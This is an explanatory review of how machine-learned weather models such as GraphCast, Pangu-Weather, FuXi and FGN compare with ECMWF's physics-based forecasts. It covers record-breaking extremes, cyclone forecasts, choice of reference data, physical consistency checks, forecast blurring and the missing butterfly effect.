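In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined whether models with good average scores also forecast unprecedented weather well. They compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from Fudan University.

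The limits for a record were the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of almost all the models. They were set separately for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for many.

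With 244,450 cells and two test times a day, the year contains about 179 million cases, and only about 1 in 1,100 is a heat record. If a model's squared error on heat records were ten times as large as on other cases, its mean squared error for the year would rise by less than 1%, which would be easy to miss.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is for), and all three learned models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The ranking also reversed for record events in 2018.

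The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The learned models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so a forecaster who compared them with each other would often have found them agreeing on a wrong forecast.

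### The forecaster's dilemma

Record events are test cases chosen by their outcome, which creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If a forecaster adds 3°C to every forecast, the forecasts get worse on ordinary days but may look excellent on days that break a heat record. A test restricted to those record days favors these exaggerated forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether exaggerated forecasts explained HRES's advantage on record days. All the models had errors of similar size over all days, so HRES was not gaining that advantage by exaggerating everywhere. Exaggeration also raises recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast, but lowers precision, the share of forecast records that occurred. HRES had the higher precision at any given recall. Finally, in cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record,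 whether or not it occurred, HRES still had smaller errors.

Selecting cases by outcome also distorts the test results of a model that does not exaggerate. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were high.

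If the possible temperatures on certain days follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, a perfect forecast of the mean is 38°C. Where the record is 40°C, the days that break it average 41.1°C, so the forecast looks 3.1°C too low on those days. It looks 4.7°C too low on average on days that beat the record by more than 2°C, and 6.6°C too low on days that beat it by more than 4°C. The error grows almost linearly with the margin, even though nothing limits how high the forecast can go.

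The growing error is therefore weak evidence of a cap. But selection alone does not explain why HRES did better on the same records, because a single physical run that differed from the mean only by chance would, on average, be too low by the same amount as the mean.

### Two versions of the truth

Part of HRES's advantage came from the reference data. Zhang and colleagues followed the custom of scoring learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimate of the atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. This avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets, but it also means that HRES and the learned models are scored against different data. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES again did better on record events.

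Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table shows the errors of two-day forecasts for the record events identified using ERA5.

| Model | Heat records, scored against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, scored against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind records, scored against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, scored against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
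|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For the same forecasts of the same heat records, HRES was the worst model when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0. The heat result of Zhang and colleagues therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference dataset. Their wind result depends less on that choice, since HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records against either dataset. However, this advantage shrank or reversed in cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a wind record.

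The two datasets also differ on which events were records. In this version of the test, only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 are also records in HRES-fc0. Neither dataset is a direct measurement, so the difference does not show which is closer to the real temperature.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

To warn the public about a record, a forecaster needs its probability, which a forecast of the mean does not give. ECMWF estimates such probabilities with an ensemble of about 50 runs that start from slightly different states. If five of 50 runs pass the old record, the forecast probability is 10%. Several newer learned models also produce ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same historical data.

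Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on land in 2022. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual temperature and $u$ is the old record, the score for one heat forecast is

$$\int_u^\infty \bigl[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ equals 1 if the actual temperature was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score covers only temperatures above the record, but the testers compute it for every day. On a day without a record, any probability that the forecast gave to one counts against it, so exaggeration does not pay.

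When tested against ERA5, all four learned ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS on heat and cold records. For heat, they were 18% to 34% better two days ahead and 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. For wind, three of the four beat IFS-ENS at the old record, but two of those three no longer did so for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth was 29% worse than IFS-ENS two days ahead.

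One of the four was FGN, a Google DeepMind model also known as WeatherNext 2. It scored 21% better than IFS-ENS on heat records two days ahead, but about 99% of the gain came from days without a record, when FGN gave a lower probability of one. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they are not evidence that FGN is better at predicting the records that do happen. For heat far beyond the old record, the learned ensembles' lead grew to between 55% and 62%, but 2022 had only 28 such cases, and some were probably from the same heatwave.

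In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted the heat records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble forecast. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, IFS-ENS missed 39–45% of the 2022 records in this way, depending on the lead time, while FGN missed 9–17%. A simple statistical correction reduced the IFS-ENS share to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than FGN on scores that also count false alarms.

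FGN's extra training on HRES-fc0 may have helped it in this test, and the results against ERA5 were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again beat IFS-ENS, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of a learned ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS. Some of those misses arise because a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast describes a whole grid cell. Even so, a user who took the hottest member as the worst case would often have been wrong.

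### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

A local record may be ordinary elsewhere. A global model's training data could include many instances of 45°C, even if the place being forecast had never reached that temperature. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the extremes from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

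Sun and colleagues trained one version of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they deleted every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the training data. For a control version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

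They then tested all the versions on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The full version and the control forecast the strengthening fairly well, though both made the cyclones somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the typical pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken.

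In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of the storm with the model version trained without strong cyclones, combining each of its five training runs with 51 slightly different starting states. In all 255, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. Comparing forecasts from different seeds and starting states would not have revealed the error, because every forecast made it.

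The average scores did not reveal the problem either. All three versions did about equally well on global weather and weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong cyclones forecast their tracks about as well as the full version did.

The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Such storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and the relation between wind and pressure also differs. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, FourCastNet still forecast strengthening there. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific test cyclones, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

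Later work by Sun, Hassanzadeh and others found a similar transfer in a real event, the 2024 flooding rain in Dubai. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the rainfall was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar weather systems over other regions in the training data and call the transfer "translocation". Hassanzadeh described it as unexpected, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

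Because of translocation, a local record does not necessarily test whether a model can extrapolate. Some of the 2020 records may have had close precedents elsewhere, in which case the learned models' errors on them were not failures of extrapolation. Likewise, good scores on the 2022 records do not show that a learned model can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere. The only controlled evidence on that question comes from the FourCastNet experiment, which tested one older model that forecasts a single outcome. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share its weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

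### Cyclone tracks and the hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have forecast cyclone tracks very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each ensemble, they turned the members' forecast positions into a smooth probability map and looked up the value at the cyclone's observed position.

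In 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of the 41 cyclones that qualified for this score. The average gap in score implies that FGN typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times as much probability as IFS-ENS did. An operational version of GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, beat IFS-ENS on 78% of these cyclones. In the 2021–2023 tests, the learned models' lead was smaller, and a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS on 68% of cyclones.

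The benchmark included a cyclone only if at least ten members of every ensemble contained it at five or more forecast times, which excluded 12 of the 53 cyclones from 2025. This rule probably did not create FGN's lead, since 79% of its members contained the right cyclone, compared with 66% for IFS-ENS. But the benchmark tested only cyclones that formed, so it cannot count those that an ensemble predicted but that never appeared. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

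Real-time forecasts provide a different kind of check, because nobody can select storms or tune a model on them before they happen. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy's view that, by the end of that season, it was already one of the best models for predicting both path and strength. Google DeepMind released the model openly in August 2026, and the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

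*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports verification data for the 2026 season up to 10 September. Google DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts.

In early October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. According to Meszaros, conventional models at first forecast a track much further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of the year, so the Atlantic figures up to September cover only weaker storms. The National Hurricane Center normally publishes its final verification of a season the following year. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses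 Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, cautions against crediting every learned model with Google DeepMind's success.

Two seasons of real-time forecasts provide strong evidence about cyclone tracks but little about extrapolation, because, as Sun and colleagues note, large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's track, and those winds are not rare even when the cyclone is. Unusual tracks may be harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare cyclones that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

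### Peak winds and an imperfect reference

FGN's lead in forecasting where strong winds would occur did not extend to their strength, which warnings also need. Chalumeau and colleagues found that, up to intermediate lead times, both FGN and GenCast underestimated the peak winds of the 2025 cyclones relative to HRES-fc0. IFS-ENS's average error stayed within 10%.

The peak winds in ERA5 were even weaker than those in the learned forecasts. ERA5 is known to understate these winds because its grid is too coarse for the narrow ring of violent wind around a cyclone's centre. A model that reproduced ERA5 exactly would therefore have zero error when tested against ERA5 but would still understate the peak winds. After training on ERA5 and then on HRES-fc0, FGN and GenCast still produced cyclones whose winds and pressures more closely resembled ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the earlier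 training data still influences the models, but their comparison cannot establish the cause.

The same fault can make a sound forecast look wrong. In the tests on cyclones from 2021 to 2023, IFS-ENS forecast stronger winds than ERA5 at every lead time. Chalumeau and colleagues attribute this difference to ERA5's weak winds, but a comparison with ERA5 alone would make IFS-ENS appear to exaggerate. Forecasting agencies also publish estimates of each cyclone's peak wind, but these describe the wind sustained over a minute or longer, so a tester cannot compare them directly with the instantaneous wind in a model's grid cell.

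### Rank histograms and ensemble spread

An ensemble is overconfident when its members are too close together, which a rank histogram can reveal. With 49 members sorted from the weakest wind to the strongest, the actual wind can fall in any of 50 positions, from below all the members to above them all. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, each position is equally likely and gets about 2% of the cases, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means that the members are too close together, so the actual wind falls outside their range too often. A hump in the middle means that they are too far apart, and a pile-up at one end means that the forecasts are consistently too weak or too strong.

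For the 2025 cyclones, the rank histograms of FGN and GenCast were U-shaped at intermediate lead times, which means the models were overconfident. The observed wind exceeded every ensemble member more often than it fell below all of them. IFS-ENS had a hump-shaped histogram, so it was underconfident about the same winds.

For temperature, the pattern was reversed. Wessel and colleagues divided each ensemble's spread by the typical error of its mean, a ratio that should be close to 1. For IFS-ENS, it was 0.65 to 0.70 at short lead times and about 0.88 after five days, while FGN and GenCast appeared well calibrated. A user who trusts an ensemble's spread for temperature could therefore be misled by its spread for cyclone winds.

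A flat histogram does not rule out overconfidence, because opposite faults in the forecasts for different cyclones can cancel out, as they can in the overall calibration error. A few cyclones like Lee, for which every ensemble member is wrong in the same direction, would barely change the histogram's shape.

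## Weather models tested against atmospheric physics

Which weather model performed best on the heat records of 2020 depended on the choice of reference data. Physical laws provide a test that depends less on such data. Whatever weather follows, a forecast should conserve the mass of the air, and its winds should be consistent with its pressures. A purely learned model has no such laws built in and is trained only on examples that roughly obey them.

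In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) applied nine physical checks to ten-day forecasts that started on each day of 2020. They tested HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid.

### Mass, water and energy

The simplest check concerns dry air. Over ten days the atmosphere has practically no source or sink of it, so the total should stay constant. Surface pressure $p_s$ is the weight of the air above each square metre, so dividing it by the acceleration of gravity $g$ gives the mass of that air. Subtracting the mass of water vapour $W$ and adding up all grid cells, each with area $A_i$, gives the total mass of dry air:

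$$M_d(t) = \sum_i A_i\left(\frac{p_{s,i}(t)}{g} - W_i(t)\right).$$

Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to this total over the forecast and divide the line's slope by the starting mass to get the drift in percent per day.

Total water vapour and total energy change through evaporation, rain, sunlight and heat loss, so the score for each is the model's drift minus the drift in ERA5. The energy total includes the heat in the air, the latent heat in its water vapour and the kinetic energy of the wind. The table gives the drifts over ten days. FuXi is missing because the forecast archive lacks its humidity data.

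| Drift (% per day) | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | −0.101 | −0.270 | +0.185 | +0.018 |
| Total energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 |

GraphCast lost dry air ten times as fast as HRES gained it, but the loss over ten days lowered the average surface pressure by only about 0.3 hPa, far less than the pressure changes in ordinary weather. The errors in water vapour were larger. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast gained about 1.8% in ten days and Pangu-Weather lost about 2.7%.

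Total energy drifted more than four times as fast in the physics-based HRES as in GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues expected some drift in HRES, because forecasting centres optimise such models for accuracy over days rather than for long-term budgets. GraphCast's drift is also low partly because some of its errors offset each other. Latent heat makes up roughly 2% of the atmosphere's energy, so GraphCast's extra water vapour would raise the total by about 0.004% a day, while its lost dry air would lower it by about 0.003%.

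NeuralGCM's dry-air result is weak evidence about the model because the archive contains no surface pressure for it, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead. For models that output only sea-level pressure, they had to estimate surface pressure. Applying the same estimate to HRES raised its drift over the first 12 hours from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day but did not change its ten-day drift. Very short forecasts are therefore a poor basis for this check.

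### The energy spectrum and effective resolution

Any map of the winds is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Long waves describe features such as the jet stream, and short ones describe sharp fronts and small storms. The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe. The kinetic energy at each wavenumber is

$$E(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat{u}_{k,m}|^2 + |\hat{v}_{k,m}|^2\right),$$

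where $\hat{u}_{k,m}$ and $\hat{v}_{k,m}$ are the strengths of the east–west and north–south winds in each wave pattern with that wavenumber.

Kasteleyn and colleagues measure how much detail a forecast retains by dividing its energy at each wavenumber by ERA5's. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which this ratio drops below 0.5 for five wavenumbers in a row. The best possible value is 111.5 km, or 315.2 km for NeuralGCM, which has a coarser grid. The table gives the effective resolution for winds about 5.5 km above the ground.

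| Effective resolution (km) | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| NeuralGCM | 315.2 | 315.2 | 315.2 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269.3 | 486.3 | 504.6 |
| GraphCast | 320.1 | 870.4 | 1,127.2 |
| FuXi | 334.3 | 725.5 | 3,128.4 |

The exact figures depend on the cut-off. In a separate sensitivity test, GraphCast's ten-day score was 702 km with a cut-off of 0.3, 1,251 km with 0.5 and 2,107 km with 0.7. Kasteleyn and colleagues do not explain why the 1,251 km figure differs from the 1,127 km in their main results. With a cut-off of 0.9, NeuralGCM scored worse than Pangu-Weather. They give this as a reason to reject 0.9, since they regard NeuralGCM as good at fine detail. This reasoning is partly circular, because the score is supposed to measure fine detail. But at every cut-off, all three purely learned models lost detail between their 12-hour and ten-day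 forecasts.

### Why training on squared error blurs forecasts

Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and the starting data do not determine which. If a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0, a forecast of a storm at A is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong at both towns, which meteorologists call the double penalty, and its squared error is 2. Its average error is therefore 1. A forecast of half a storm at each town always has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of two half-storms, which cannot happen.

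Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, prove a general version. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, and its missing energy at wavenumber $\ell$ and lead time $\tau$ is

$$E_{\text{true}}(\ell) - E_{\text{forecast}}(\ell,\tau) = \text{Var}_\ell(\tau),$$

where $\text{Var}_\ell(\tau)$ is the variance among the futures that are possible from the same starting state. In the example of the two towns, the real weather always has an energy of 1 and the forecast has 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. The missing 0.5 is the variance, 0.25 at each town.

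Small features lose the most energy, because a given displacement is a larger share of their wavelength. If a forecast shifts a wave of amplitude $A$ by an angle $\Delta\theta$ around the globe, its mean squared error is $A^2[1 - \cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)]$, where $\ell$ is the number of wavelengths around the globe. Shifting a 200 km wave by 50 km gives an error of $A^2$, twice the error from leaving the wave out, while the same shift gives an error of less than $0.001A^2$ for a wave 8,000 km long.

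Garg and colleagues compared ten learned models. The seven trained on squared error or a similar point-by-point score all lost fine-scale energy, although their network designs were very different. The three trained on other scores kept it. The models also differed in their data and training methods, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Subich and colleagues (2025), whom Garg and colleagues cite, provide stronger evidence. They changed only GraphCast's training score, and its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

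A forecast can also have too much fine-scale energy. Garg and colleagues define effective resolution slightly differently, as the finest scale at which a forecast has at least half of ERA5's energy. FengWu got a perfect score on this measure at day 15 because it had generated so much spurious energy that the ratio stayed above one half at every scale. Their other two spectral scores penalise excess energy as well as missing energy. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that FuXi also had too much energy at the finest scales, and they suspect noise between neighbouring grid cells.

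### Winds that fit the pressure

Air does not flow straight from high to low pressure, because the Earth's rotation deflects it. In large weather systems away from the equator, the push from the pressure difference and the effect of rotation nearly cancel. The wind then blows along lines of equal pressure, and blows faster where the lines are closer together. This is geostrophic balance. The balanced east–west and north–south winds are

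$$u_g = -\frac{1}{fR}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \phi}, \qquad v_g = \frac{1}{fR\cos\phi}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \lambda}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the geopotential (the height of a surface of constant pressure, multiplied by gravity), $\phi$ is latitude, $\lambda$ is longitude, $R$ is the Earth's radius and $f$ is the strength of the rotation effect at that latitude.

Real winds depart somewhat from this balance, especially in storms, so a good forecast should depart from it as much as ERA5 does. After ten days, the typical departure exceeded ERA5's by 0.2 m/s for HRES, 1.8 m/s for Pangu-Weather, 2.1 m/s for GraphCast and 28.8 m/s for FuXi. NeuralGCM's was 0.5 m/s smaller than ERA5's. FuXi's winds largely no longer matched its pressure field. Noise may exaggerate its figure, because the formula uses the slope of $\Phi$, and small bumps in $\Phi$ can be steep.

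Kasteleyn and colleagues cite Bonavita (2024), *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, for the warning that a learned forecast can look plausible and still be physically inconsistent. A deep low-pressure system without strong winds circling it would be an extreme example.

### Why a blurred forecast can look too well balanced

Hydrostatic balance is the vertical counterpart. Gravity pulls a layer of air down, and the higher pressure beneath it holds it up. Warm air is less dense, so a layer between two fixed pressures is thicker when it is warmer. For the layer between 850 and 500 hPa, the residual is

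$$\epsilon_h = \left|(\Phi_{500} - \Phi_{850}) - R_d\,\bar{T}_v \ln\frac{850}{500}\right|,$$

where $R_d$ is the gas constant of dry air and $\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's average temperature, corrected for moisture. At 270 K (−3°C) the layer is about 4.2 km thick, and each extra degree adds about 16 m.

On this check, every model was closer to perfect balance than ERA5. After ten days, the typical residual was 1.7 m²/s² below ERA5's for HRES and 19.5 m²/s² below it for GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues see the lower residuals as a sign of smoothing. If the layer's thickness term is 30 m²/s² too large for its temperature in one possible future and 30 m²/s² too small in another, the average of the two futures is perfectly balanced.

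Averaging also preserves mass, because if every possible future has the same total mass, so does their average. But averaging can reduce kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the wind speed. If the wind is 20 m/s from the west in one future and 20 m/s from the east in another, the average has no wind and no kinetic energy. The energy spectrum can therefore reveal blurring that the mass and hydrostatic checks cannot.

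It is unclear how much of the gap in hydrostatic balance is a fault. ERA5's imbalance comes mainly from interpolating between levels and merging observations with a model, so a forecast with less imbalance may simply lack some of ERA5's artefacts.

Changing the reference data reversed one ranking, as it did for the heat records. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared how often different lapse rates (how quickly temperature falls with height) occurred. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM were closer to ERA5 than HRES was, but HRES was the closest of the three to the ECMWF estimates from which its forecasts start. The drifts in mass, water and energy over ten days were nearly the same with either reference.

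### A wrong model can pass many checks

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, argue that a model can pass an incomplete set of physical checks and still have the wrong dynamics. Their example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring without friction. In suitable units, its position $q$ and momentum $p$ trace a circle, and its energy $\frac{1}{2}(q^2 + p^2)$ stays constant. A model that follows the same circle 5% too fast also conserves energy exactly, but after ten true cycles it has completed ten and a half, so its predicted state is on the opposite side of the circle from the true one. A model that has the right timing but lets the motion die away would pass a check on the period and fail the energy check.

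In general, let $F$ be the true rule for how a system changes from each state. For each physical law $j$, let $Q_j$ be a residual that is zero when a rule obeys that law. If testers can check only the laws in a set $J$, the candidate rules that pass are

$$\mathfrak{F}_J = \{\tilde{F} : Q_j[\tilde{F}] = 0 \text{ for every } j \text{ in } J\}.$$

Adding another law can shrink this set, but the rules that remain may still be far from $F$. A complete set of laws would leave only $F$, but testers know only some of the laws and can check those only at the times and places in the model's output.

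The argument applies to hybrid models too. A hybrid conserves total mass by design if its equations conserve mass and its neural network can only move mass around, but how much mass moves between regions still depends on what the network has learned. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that NeuralGCM was the most stable of the learned models they tested and report that it costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

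Lassen and colleagues propose another kind of test, in which researchers identify patterns in how the real atmosphere develops and check whether a model reproduces them. They applied it to the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale circulation around the North Pole. When this circulation is unusual in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, it can affect the weather below for several weeks.

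They chose 772 winter dates in ERA5 when the index was close to neutral. Then they searched for earlier conditions, such as strong upward-moving atmospheric waves, that distinguished dates after which the index rose from those after which it fell. After discarding patterns that did not recur reliably across winters, they kept 672 combinations of conditions. For each combination, they compared the average and spread of the index in ERA5 with those in forecasts from the same dates.

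FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time, but by day 10 it reproduced the patterns worst. Averaged over days 6 to 10, its error in the mean index was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather and 0.17 for GraphCast. On dates followed by a strong fall in the index, this error was 0.33 for FengWu and 0.27 for GraphCast, even though FengWu's individual forecasts of the index were more accurate.

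These results show that the test measures something average error misses, but they are weaker evidence that the models have the wrong physics. Some of the conditions summarise up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the models do not receive, so a mismatch may reflect missing information. The 672 combinations also share the same 772 dates, so they are far from independent, and most of those dates come from years the models trained on.

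### The missing butterfly effect

Learned models clearly fail a physical test of how quickly tiny errors grow, and this failure may be part of the reason they forecast so well. In the simplest chaotic systems, errors double at a fixed rate, so each tenfold reduction in the starting error lengthens the forecast by the same amount of time. In principle, forecasts of such systems could extend arbitrarily far ahead.

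In physics-based models of the atmosphere, by contrast, smaller disturbances grow faster, because they first spread through small, short-lived motions and then pass to larger ones. The smallest grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further improvement in the starting data improves the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it puts a finite limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

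Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect. Disturbances in these models grow, but at about the same rate whatever their size. For larger disturbances, learned and physics-based models behave similarly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and a 2026 follow-up, which found the same result in models of very different designs, including NeuralGCM. The follow-up also showed that rapid error growth in several models was only rounding noise from graphics processors.

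### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then trained networks with the same design and data to predict the previous day's weather from each day's weather, which they call backcasting. They count a prediction as useful until the correlation between its departures from the seasonal average and the real departures drops below 0.6. On ERA5, their forecasts were useful for 9.1 days ahead and their backcasts for 6.5 days into the past.

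Physics suggests that this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information. The flow of heat along a metal bar is a simple case. A ripple in temperature with wavenumber $k$ fades as

$$\hat{T}(k,t) = \hat{T}(k,0)\,e^{-\kappa k^2 t},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the bar conducts heat. Running time backwards turns the decay into growth. If a ripple shrinks to a thousandth of its size in an hour, an error of the same wavelength grows a thousandfold in an hour of backward calculation. An error of half that wavelength has four times the exponent, so it grows by a factor of a trillion. For similar reasons, running a physics-based simulation backwards soon makes it blow up. A successful backcast therefore seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which gives such processes a direction in time.

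Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both puzzles to coarse-grained training data, which omit the small, fast motions in which errors grow fastest, both forward and backward in time. A network trained without these motions learns their average effect on the large-scale weather but cannot reproduce their rapid error growth. The simplified system it learns is easier to predict and reverse than the real atmosphere. It still has a direction in time, since backcasts are consistently worse than forecasts.

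They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a small set of equations that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. It has eight slow variables $X_i$ arranged in a ring, each linked to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$. With the settings they used, the equations are

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = 20 - X_i + (X_{i+1} - X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1} - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j},$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt} = -10\,Y_{i,j} + 100\,(Y_{i,j-1} - Y_{i,j+2})\,Y_{i,j+1} + X_i.$$

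The product terms pass energy between neighbouring variables, $-X_i$ and $-10Y_{i,j}$ act as friction, the 20 is a constant forcing, and the last term in each equation links the slow and fast variables.

Because the equations are known exactly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues could control which variables the networks were given. They trained 12 networks of the same design with the same squared-error score. Half received only the slow variables, and the rest received all of them. The time steps ranged from the equivalent of about 36 minutes of weather to 6 hours.

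The networks with the coarsest data behaved like learned weather models. They forecast the slow variables well, could backcast, and lacked the butterfly effect. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. With complete data, the networks' backcasts blew up and tiny errors grew rapidly, as the equations require, but forecast errors were about seven times as large. All 12 networks were trained on squared error, so the tendency to forecast an average cannot be the main reason the butterfly effect is missing, though it explains the blurring.

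Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because its developers released separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them, using the longest steps possible. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the 24-hour one gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, smaller disturbances grew faster, much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

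This result is less clear-cut than the one from Lorenz 96. The 1-hour network feeds its output back in 24 times a day, so its errors have more chances to build up, which may explain part of the lost range. It also became unstable near the poles and generated fine-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its behaviour only "butterfly-like", because ERA5 omits many small motions even at hourly steps.

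### What a failed check means for a forecaster

A model that lacks the butterfly effect can still be used to forecast large-scale weather a few days ahead, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard the missing effect as a source of forecast skill. They compare it to the way many conventional weather models leave out sound waves because these hardly affect the weather. The comparison is imperfect because small, fast motions do affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the absence of these motions helps explain why learned models struggle with unprecedented extremes, but nobody has yet tested this.

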